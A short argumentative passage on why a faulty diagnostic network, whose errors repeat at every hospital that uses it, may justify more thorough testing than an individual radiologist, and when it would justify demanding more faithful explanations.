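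The number of people affected may also justify treating experts and AI systems differently. If a radiologist picks up a bad habit, her own patients suffer, and a colleague with different habits may notice. A faulty network can make the same mistake at every hospital that uses it. This is a good reason to test the network more thoroughly than we test radiologists, but it justifies demanding more faithful explanations only if the hospitals rely on those explanations to reveal the fault.
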